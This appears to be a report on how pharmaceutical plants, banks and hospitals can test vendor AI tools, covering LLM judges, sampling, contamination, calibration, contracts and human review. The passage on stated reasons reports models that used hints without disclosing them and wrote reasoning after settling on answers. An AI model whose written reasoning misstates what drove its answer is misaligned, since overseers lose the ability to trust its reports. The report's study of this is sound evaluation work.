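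Other evidence supports using language models as judges. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of several models matched the original expert panels better than a second human panel did, although the second panel had rescored only 30 cases. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared five ways of setting up a judge. Putting the whole rubric into one prompt worked best, and splitting it into separate criteria did worse. The single prompt matched or beat non-expert graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues still advise checking a judge against domain experts. So does *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint advice from government bodies in ten jurisdictions, issued by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

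**Correcting for the judge's errors.** The check against experts gives two numbers. For a judge, sensitivity is the share of good summaries that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it rejects. The summaries it passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones that slipped through:

observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to adjust the results of imperfect medical tests:

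true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose experts pick out 100 good and 100 bad summaries, and the judge passes 99 of the good ones but rejects only 60 of the bad ones. It then passes 950 of 1,000 new summaries. Corrected for the judge's errors, the pass rate is (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.59, or 93.2%. The tool therefore fails on about 68 summaries in 1,000, rather than the 50 that the judge rejected.

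An LLM judge's raw score can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its raw score is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when the true rate is above that.

The corrected figure is also less certain than might be expected from 1,000 results. With the formula that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval for the plant's summaries runs from about 89% to over 99%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity, because one wrongly rejected summary in 100 could reflect a true rate of wrong rejections near zero or near 5%. Having the judge grade more new summaries would barely narrow the interval, so the plant would do better to have experts label more good ones.

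In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the correction into a pass rule. Suppose the plant will accept the tool only if fewer than 5% of its summaries are bad. If exactly 5% were bad, this judge would flag 60% of the bad summaries and 1% of the good ones, or 3.95% of all summaries. Allowing for uncertainty about the judge lowers the limit to about 2%, so the tool passes only if the judge flags no more than 20 of the 1,000 summaries. The judge flagged 50, so the tool fails.

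**Recalibrating after an update.** The denominator of the correction is 0.59 here. If a judge is barely better than guessing, the denominator approaches zero and the correction magnifies small errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the denominator also depends on whose answers the judge is grading. On biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. When Fiedler calibrated a judge on one model and used the result to compare the two, the comparison could favor the wrong model with high confidence. So a plant that calibrated its judge on summaries from the old version has to calibrate it again on summaries from the new one.

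Changing the judge or rewording its prompt also changes the scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that ignoring these choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. The plant should therefore use the same judge version and prompt throughout the test.

If the tool works well, bad summaries for the calibration will be hard to find. The plant could create some by deleting facts from good summaries, but the judge may treat these differently from summaries the tool itself got wrong. Li and colleagues describe a judge whose kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the medical concepts it was checking.

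At a plant with a few hundred summaries, experts can probably grade them all, which is the approach preferred in draft Annex 22. An automated judge makes more sense for a bank with thousands of narratives a month. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a compromise in which the judge refers uncertain cases to a person.

### The plant's protocol

Suppose the plant now wants the tool to propose a class again, for staff to confirm or change. Draft Annex 22 might still exclude this use in Europe. The plant tests the tool's proposed class without counting on staff to correct it.

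Critical deviations are a tenth of the total, which makes a simple random sample inefficient. Among 500 random deviations, about 50 would be critical. To show a miss rate under 10%, the tool could miss at most one of those 50. A tool with a true miss rate of 4% would fail that test 60% of the time. With 200 critical deviations, it could miss up to 12, and the same tool would pass more than 90% of the time.

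The plant opens about 400 deviations a year, so it has had only 200 critical ones in five years, and they are hard to find. If the plant collects only deviations that staff marked as critical, it leaves out the ones staff missed, which are probably the hardest to classify. By the panel's figures, staff marked 270 of the 2,000 deviations as critical, and 180 of those were. The other 20 are among the 1,730 that staff marked "not critical", and experts would have to read all 1,730 to be sure of finding them. Looking for deviations that a later investigation upgraded is quicker, but it leaves out errors nobody has noticed.

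| Item | What the plant writes down before testing |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The tool proposes a class and a summary; staff confirm or change the class |
| Serious error | A critical deviation classed as "not critical" |
| Lesser error | A non-critical deviation classed as "critical" |
| Population | Deviations at all three sites under the current procedures |
| Cases | 200 critical and 300 random non-critical, one per incident, none used to train the model |
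| Correct answers | Two experts label each case separately and a third settles disagreements; none of them sees the class chosen by staff or by the tool |
| Runs | One per case at the live settings, spread over several days; 30 borderline cases ten times each, reported separately |
| Pass rule for the class | At most 12 of the 200 missed and at most 21 of the 300 wrongly raised, which shows both rates to be under 10% |
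| Pass rule for the summary | At most 8 of the 300 non-critical summaries fail the rubric, which shows a failure rate under 5% |
| After a failure | Record it, investigate it, and retest any corrected version on new cases |

The limit for missed deviations is so strict that a tool only as good as staff, who miss 10%, would nearly always fail. A five-point margin would raise the limit from 12 misses to 21, but the plant keeps the stricter rule because it expects staff to pay less attention once the tool is on.

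In the test, the tool misses 8 critical deviations and wrongly raises 15 others to critical, so the class passes. With 8 misses, the plant can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 7%. But 40% of the test set is critical, so the plant has to convert the results to normal conditions before reporting them. Among 1,000 ordinary deviations, 100 would be critical, and the tool would miss 4 of them. It would also wrongly raise 45 of the other 900 to critical, so about a third of its "critical" proposals would be wrong.

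The results by site are less reassuring because the packaging site has had only 15 critical deviations in five years. Even a perfect score on 15 cases shows only that the miss rate is below 18%. Pharmaceutical Online describes a tool that underrated every serious deviation at a packaging site, which is a reason to take this uncertainty seriously. The plant switches the class on at the other two sites and leaves it off at the packaging site.

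The summary tool fails the test because 11 of its 300 summaries omit how long the fault lasted. That is 3.7%, below the 5% limit, but the true rate could be as high as 6%. The vendor rewrites the tool's standing instructions so that every summary states the duration. The plant then needs 300 new cases, since a vendor that knows which summaries failed can fix those without fixing the general problem. The plant also has to count its attempts, because a tool that is just bad enough to fail has a 5% chance of passing each test and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five fresh tests. The draft annex would require plants to record which data they used for testing, when, and how many times.

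### Inputs and errors beyond the test

Statistical confidence accounts only for random sampling error within the population the plant sampled. If the plant starts to make an injectable product next spring, its operators will describe faults that appear nowhere in the archive, and the 7% figure won't apply to them. It also won't apply to records that use a new abbreviation or a new form that operators fill in on a tablet. The plant can write difficult test cases, such as a record that uses "CR2" or one that mentions a sterility failure partway through a long note about cleaning. These are worth running, and one bad failure can be enough to stop a release. But they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how often such records will turn up.

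Some errors are also too rare to measure. To show that the tool misses fewer than one critical deviation in 1,000, the plant would need 2,995 critical deviations without a single miss, which would take 75 years at 40 a year. A large hospital has enough messages to test for much rarer errors, but to show an error rate under one in 10,000, it would need 29,956 urgent messages, which would take nurses about 2,500 hours to label at five minutes each. A model judge would not solve this, because if the true failure rate is one in 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it raises about ten false alarms for every real failure.

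Pooling cases from several plants would help only if the plants all use the same version of the tool in much the same way. If agents change every few weeks, as Veeva's did in autumn 2026, a plant that needs years to collect its cases would be combining results from versions that no longer exist.

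## What can be learned about a model no one can inspect

The model developer and the vendor have seen the model handle far more cases than any one customer can test, so the plant should ask them what they know. Most of what they can share describes the model in general or the vendor's procedures, and little of it helps predict whether the tool will classify the plant's next deviation correctly.

### What the model developer provides

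Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, a document that reports test results, safety checks and known weaknesses. The plant can look up the date the training data ends and any weakness the developer admits, such as inventing details when a document is incomplete. To find the right card, the plant needs the vendor to tell it which model version the tool uses.

Many of the results in a system card are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a high score shows that the model can answer such questions when given everything it needs. The plant's tool also depends on the vendor's standing instructions, the past records it looks up and the operators' abbreviations. Suppose the model answers 98% of questions correctly with the right record and none without it, but the tool finds the right record only 80% of the time. The tool then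 answers about 78% of questions correctly (0.98 × 0.80), which the plant could not predict from the 98% alone. A new model with a higher score may do worse in the tool, because the vendor wrote the tool's instructions for the old model.

Under the EU AI Act, companies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems are entitled to more than the system card. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer must give them documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but may protect trade secrets. The minimum contents, listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII*, include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date and relevant software versions, but not test results.

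The vendor receives this documentation, and the plant has no right to it. Other items go only to regulators. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a voluntary code of practice that includes the *Model Documentation Form*, on which developers mark each item as meant for downstream companies, the EU's AI Office or national authorities. The authorities get their items only on request, and according to the form they can ask only for what they strictly need, for example to assess a high-risk system whose provider did not make the underlying model. A regulator could therefore learn things about the plant's classifier that neither the plant nor the vendor knows.

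### What the vendor provides

A vendor's validation package mostly shows that the software around the model works: the button produces a draft, only authorised staff can use it, and the audit trail records who accepted the text. The plant can reuse this evidence as it would for any other release. If the package also gives an accuracy figure, the plant needs to know whose records the vendor used and how many, which model version it tested, and what it counted as an error.

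The wording of a vendor's claim matters too. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which, read literally, means only that the linked sources exist. A tool can link to a real case and still misstate what the court decided. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

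Vendors may also report figures from live use, such as how much of each draft users change. In a two-month pilot in 2024, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 visit notes and checked 356 of them for errors. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the text. But according to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, 18% of the checked notes left something out, 11.5% contained invented content, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. If the checked notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had such an error.

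A study at the New York hospital system NYU Langone gives a further reason to distrust edit rates. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a tool built into Epic's records system. The paper lists Epic among its authors' affiliations. Junior doctors changed less of the AI's drafts than of summaries written by physicians, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI's drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A low edit rate can mean that the drafts are good or that people are not reading them closely.

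### Epic's sepsis model

The best-documented comparison between a vendor's figures and its customers' measurements involves a sepsis model rather than a language model. Epic released the model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from data in the patient's record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported its accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

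*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's predictive models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model at four health systems. The table compares the two papers' AUROC figures with Epic's.

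| Epic model | Epic's figure | Measured by others |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (0.54–0.72 at individual sites) |
| Sepsis, version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems |
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 |

At the University of Michigan in 2021, the first version caught only 33% of sepsis cases at the alert threshold in use, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's alerts partly reflected what the doctor already suspected. The model could therefore score well in the vendor's test without giving doctors new information.

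Epic's figures for the second version held up. Wong and colleagues cite them from a video call with Epic, which suggests that customers may have to obtain such numbers informally. All four health systems had first tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study does not show how it performs without tuning. The score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its nurses too many alerts. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

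### Certificates and outside audits

Vendors often answer questions about AI with certificates and audit reports. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over areas such as security, and a Type 2 report covers how well those controls worked over several months. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. ISO 42001, published in 2023, covers the management of AI, including who is responsible, how the company assesses risks and how it handles changes. A vendor could have all three and still sell a classifier that misses half of the critical deviations. They are still useful, because a vendor with orderly change records is more likely to know which model it was running on a given date.

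The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes. Eleven of the 20 had supplied no SOC report, ISO 27001 certificate or equivalent, only a declaration that they had the documents. When vendors sent a SOC 2 report, the evaluators checked that it arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but did not check whether it covered AI risks. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points and had no minimum score, so a vendor could score zero on it and still reach the 371 points needed for approval.

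Testing of the product by outsiders is more informative. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits, and clinicians read the notes. All 20 products made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented content, and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the notes. The vendors produced the notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result.

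Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. A scribe that gets 30% of notes wrong would have a 49% chance of getting both right. Failing the test is therefore much stronger evidence than passing it, although the two recordings may have been unusually hard. The results also go out of date quickly. In its report on a meeting about the audit, the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, wrote that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. According to JMIR, a medical journal publisher, physicians objected that doctors are supposed to review the notes. That review matters for the risk to patients, but the tests were still accurate about what the scribes had written.

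Independent tests are uncommon. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* calls rigorous ones "scarce" and describes a test by the US Veterans Health Administration. Sixteen specialists saw actors playing patients while two ambient scribes recorded each visit, and some visits included an interpreter or noisy interruptions. Unlike a vendor's demonstration, the test included conditions the buyer chose for their difficulty. The results cover only two products as they were in February 2025.

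### What a user organisation finds for itself

A system of seven hospitals has tested one of Epic's own language model features, which summarises patients' charts, according to a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues summarised in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). Across 706 summaries, the tool used an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

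The researchers counted errors with software that splits a summary into single statements and checks each one. It flagged 11.8% of 40,452 statements as invented. The software had agreed with physicians on 97% of the 295 statements used to validate it, so the true figure could be as low as about 9% or as high as about 15% if its mistakes all went one way. That range is uncertain because the 295 statements came from only five summaries.

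A benchmark score could not have revealed how few notes the tool used, because the vendor's software probably chooses the notes before the model sees any text. Using 5.8% of them is not necessarily a fault, since many notes in a chart repeat each other. An obvious next test for the hospital is whether the unused notes contained allergies or diagnoses that the summary should have mentioned.

### Test cases the model may have seen

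A user organisation's own results can mislead if the model was trained on the test cases, because it may be recalling the answers. Testers call this contamination, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes several kinds. In the simplest, the test questions are in the training data. In another, the questions are new but based on material in the training data, as when a plant turns a published FDA warning letter into a test deviation. A test can also be too familiar in form. If every critical case contains the phrase "sterility test failed", the model can pass without the judgement that a real deviation requires.

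Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, has measurable effects. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 159 entries in two public contests for fixing software bugs. Models with undisclosed training data scored significantly lower once the researchers removed the tasks the models had probably seen. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes commercial models that could guess the hidden wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions.

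The plant cannot rule out contamination. A review of 55 studies, cited in the same work, found no detection method that is reliable in all situations. Questioning a closed model can sometimes show that it has learned a text but never that it has not, and tests on a single record are noisy, as *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) notes.

Testing on the plant's private records makes contamination unlikely unless the vendor has already used those records. The deviation tool runs on the vendor's servers, and some contracts let vendors use customers' records to improve their products. If the vendor tuned the classifier on its customers' old deviations, the plant's archive would be a poor test set because it could contain cases used in the tuning. The plant should check its contract for such a clause before choosing test cases, and ask the vendor in writing whether it has used the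 records.

Records newer than the model are safer to test with, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends test data from after the training cutoff. Developers do not always publish that date, and where it was missing, *BenchChecker* assumed a cutoff three months before release. A plant that cannot find the cutoff date can use the release date instead.

The plant sees about 40 critical deviations a year, so it has only about 40 test cases newer than a model released a year ago. To show a miss rate under 10% with 40 cases, the tool must catch all of them, and a tool with a true miss rate of 4% would do that only about 20% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to run the main test on the private archive and report the newest 40 cases separately. If the tool misses 2% of the old cases and 20% of the new ones, the plant has to find out whether the cause is contamination or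 a change in its own deviations.

### Substitutes for understanding

Nobody can read the reason for a "not critical" answer from the model's weights, so the plant might instead measure which words affected the answer, ask the model to explain it, or rely on a confidence score.

**Feature attribution.** SHAP, one of the two techniques named in draft Annex 22, divides the credit for a result among parts of the input. Suppose an operator writes that a cold room was at 12 °C for six hours. Without either detail, the classifier gives "critical" a probability of 10%. With only the temperature it gives 20%, with only the duration 30%, and with both 90%. The temperature adds 10 points on its own and 60 when the duration is already included, so its share is the average, 35 points. The duration adds 20 or 70 points, so its share is 45. Together the shares equal the full rise of 80 points.

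Eight phrases can be kept or removed in 256 combinations. If the tool shows only a class, the plant has to estimate each probability from repeated runs, and 20 runs per combination would mean 5,120 runs for one deviation. A simpler test removes one phrase at a time and takes 180 runs, including 20 of the original text. If deleting "CR2" makes "critical" much more likely, the result could prompt an expert to check how the model interprets "CR2". But attribution cannot show whether the model used a phrase sensibly, and records with phrases missing may be unlike anything an operator would write. Attribution is also hard to apply to a summary, which has no single score to divide among the phrases.

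**Stated reasons.** A language model can give a reason for the class it assigns, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for such reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that influenced the answer, and changing it must change the answer. If the last condition fails, the model reached its answer some other way and the written reasoning is a justification.

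Researchers test the second condition by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint in the prompt that a certain answer is right. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These models are old now, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites 2026 work in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

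*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites more encouraging findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. Calculating from a list of readings how long a cold room was too warm may be such a task, while choosing between two classes may not be. An earlier study summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows. Users of the deviation tool would see only the shown text, if the vendor displays any reasons.

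The plant can run a hint test itself by taking 30 deviations that the tool classed as critical, adding the sentence "The shift supervisor considers this routine" to each, and running them again. Suppose nine change to "not critical" and only two of the nine explanations mention the supervisor. The plant has then learned that the explanations are unreliable and, more importantly, that a supervisor's opinion can lower a deviation's class. It should also run the original texts twice, because some classes may change without any hint.

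Stated reasons are still useful for finding mistakes, because a false reason is good evidence that something is wrong. If the tool had explained that 12 °C is only slightly cold for a clean room, a reader would have spotted the CR2 error at once. But a sensible reason is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

A confidence score is calibrated if the tool is right 90% of the time when it reports 90%, and so on for other values. Calibration alone does not help staff choose which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting its overall accuracy. For example, if a classifier is right on 90% of deviations and always reports 90%, its scores would not help staff find the 10% it got wrong.

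The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration. It is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) scored 15 leading models on their stated confidence. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A baseline that guesses at random and states its true odds of being right scores 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than that, at 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

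These figures do not apply to the plant. The classifier that always reports 90% would have a Brier score of 0.09, better than any of the 15 models, because its task is easier. Difficulty also affects calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A threshold that works on routine deviations may therefore fail to flag the unusual ones, where staff most need a warning.

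The plant can check whether the confidence scores are useful by sorting its 500 test results by score. If seven of the eight critical deviations the tool missed are among the 50 least confident answers, staff who reread only those 50 would catch most of the misses. If the eight are scattered through the ranking, the scores won't help staff decide which answers to reread. The plant would need new cases to confirm any threshold chosen this way, and should expect to set it again when the vendor changes the model.

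### Contract terms that create evidence

Much of this testing depends on access that only the vendor can give. US bank supervisors accept that a vendor may withhold its code and data, and the plant is unlikely to get them either. A contract can still give the plant other ways to gather evidence. Besides notice of changes, four contract terms matter most.

| Term | What the plant gains | Where it falls short |
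|---|---|---|
| Test environment | It can run its own cases, including repeated runs and altered texts, without touching live records | The vendor may use a different model or settings there |
| Disclosure of the model version | It can tie each result to a version and pick newer test records | The vendor may know only a general name |
| Audit rights | It can read the vendor's test results, error logs and change records | The right usually stops at the vendor and does not reach the model developer |
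| Incident reports | It learns of errors that other customers found | Nobody reports an error that nobody noticed |

Of the four, only incident reports help with rare errors. If 500 plants of this size use the same tool, together they open about 20,000 critical deviations a year. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would appear about 20 times a year across all the plants, while this plant might wait 25 years to see it.

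Small customers seldom get these terms. A vendor that sells one shared service to thousands of customers wants the same contract with all of them, and a small clinic's fee may not cover a lawyer's time to negotiate a different one. The vendor may also regard its standing instructions and choice of model as trade secrets, and it cannot pass on rights that the model developer never gave it. Even Supply Ontario, which was buying for a whole province, accepted declarations in place of reports. Audit rights are also of little use to a customer with nobody qualified to carry out an audit.

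Buying as a group can help customers get information from vendors. The Auditor General recommended that Supply Ontario obtain security reports from every scribe vendor each year and require live demonstrations in future purchases. Clinics that buy through the province would benefit from both without having to negotiate. Laws can also help. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. Even a small European bank can cite the Act when dealing with a vendor, while a small drug maker has to request these rights without such a law behind it.

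A plant with little bargaining power should ask first for the test environment and the version name. These are easy for the vendor to provide and let the plant produce its own evidence. If the vendor refuses both, the plant can test the tool in the live system on copies of old records clearly marked as tests, provided its procedures allow this. Otherwise, it should use the tool only where a wrong answer cannot affect a regulated record or decision.

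## How much human review can support

An organisation that learns almost nothing about the model can still train a person to check each output and hold that person responsible. This makes human review practical, and regulators in all three sectors rely on it, whether to allow a language model in non-critical drug work, to place a bank's tool in a lower risk tier or to keep clinical software outside device law. But review protects patients and customers only if reviewers catch enough of the tool's errors, and an organisation can test whether they do.

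### The errors that get through

The arithmetic is short:

errors that remain = model error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct. Suppose a bank's tool drafts 10,000 case narratives a year and 3% of them leave out the reason for suspicion. If investigators catch 70% of those, they correct 210 of the 300 bad narratives, and the other 90 go into the files uncorrected.

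If a bank can accept only 50 bad narratives a year, its investigators would have to catch 83% of the bad drafts, or the model's error rate would have to fall to about 1.7%. A better model may help less than the formula suggests, because people who rarely find a mistake tend to look less carefully. At an error rate of 1%, 30 bad narratives a year would remain if investigators still caught 70% of the bad drafts, but 60 would remain if they caught only 40%.

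The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce into correct outputs. If investigators make 1% of the 9,700 good drafts wrong, they add 97 bad narratives, more than the 90 they failed to catch.

### What reviewers catch

People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. Training does not reliably prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

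For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six AI suggestions. Those doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was almost 29 percentage points lower. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

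An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced reviewers. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Users would probably not trust a real product for long if it was wrong in 30% of cases, so these drops in accuracy may overstate what happens in a clinic.

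*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The AI improved the estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time.

The closest parallel to a plausible but incomplete deviation summary comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six coding tasks each to complete with an AI agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is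 therefore poor evidence that the review worked.

Evidence from finance is mixed. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) and an abstract from the European Commission describe an experiment in which 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI's advice as often as that of an AI programmed to be fair. In a field experiment, however, loan officers improved on an already accurate algorithm by overruling it in a small number of cases, mostly where its stated factors looked inconsistent, according to the researcher Tian Lu in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Officers who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

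Review worked well in a trial of pharmacists checking that the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists each check 100 filled bottles alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition system. Alone, they rejected 81.2% of the wrong fills. When the system correctly flagged a wrong fill, they rejected it 91.8% of the time if the system gave only its advice and 96.1% of the time if it also showed its uncertainty.

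When the system approved a wrong fill, pharmacists using the two displays caught 76.7% and 83.3% of the errors, close to what they managed alone. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the difference between the displays is 23 errors caught out of 30 versus 25. The result is still encouraging, though much of it is probably due to the task. Reviewers see a reference photograph beside the photograph of the pills, which gives them everything they need to decide.

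*For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review also cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often look odd on the page, so they are easier to spot than a language model's mistakes, which usually read smoothly.

Some of the more discouraging findings may reflect who took part. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), many studies that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. A plant's quality staff may well do better than the programmers did, but they may also do worse several hours into a shift, which none of these experiments tested.

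### What moves the detection rate

Time matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of skill. Programmers who dealt with the hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it, but part of the difference must be the time it took to fix the code. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time pathologists had for half of the images. The pathologists did not abandon correct estimates more often under the time limit, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth.

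The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. If the deviation form lets staff accept a class with one click but requires a written reason to change it, the form discourages corrections. The plant could ask for a short reason whether staff accept or change the class.

Reviewers have less time for each item when volume is high. *For the record* reports that editing a draft clinical note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. At that rate, a doctor with 25 patients would need almost two hours a day to edit the notes, and a doctor who has half an hour will skim them.

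Rare errors are harder to catch. Lester and colleagues included 24 wrong bottles in every 100, so their pharmacists had good reason to stay alert, and the session lasted only about an hour. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the extra alertness after a visible failure fades quickly.

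Cutting back on checks can even be a reasonable response to a good tool. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example where looking up one figure takes three minutes and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking every line then saves time only if the error rate is above 4.5%. The paper tested this on an AI reviewer rather than on people, but a busy investigator with a tool that is wrong 1% of the time faces the same trade-off. The bank has to decide in advance that it wants every narrative checked anyway, and allow the hours for it.

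Showing the reviewer the source helps but doesn't prevent every mistake. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

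When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because the AI had already persuaded them. Either way, a citation beside an answer can make a reviewer less likely to question it.

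Links to sources also do little to expose omissions, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. A link from "the cold room exceeded 8 °C" to the operator's sentence confirms the temperature but does not show that the fault lasted six hours. The plant's reviewers need to read the original description before the summary, with a short list of facts to look for. A clearer layout may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a redesigned display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

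Evidence is divided on whether reviewers should record their own judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies with opposite results. Doctors diagnosed more accurately when they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, while veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's reading first, because those who had already decided rarely changed their minds.

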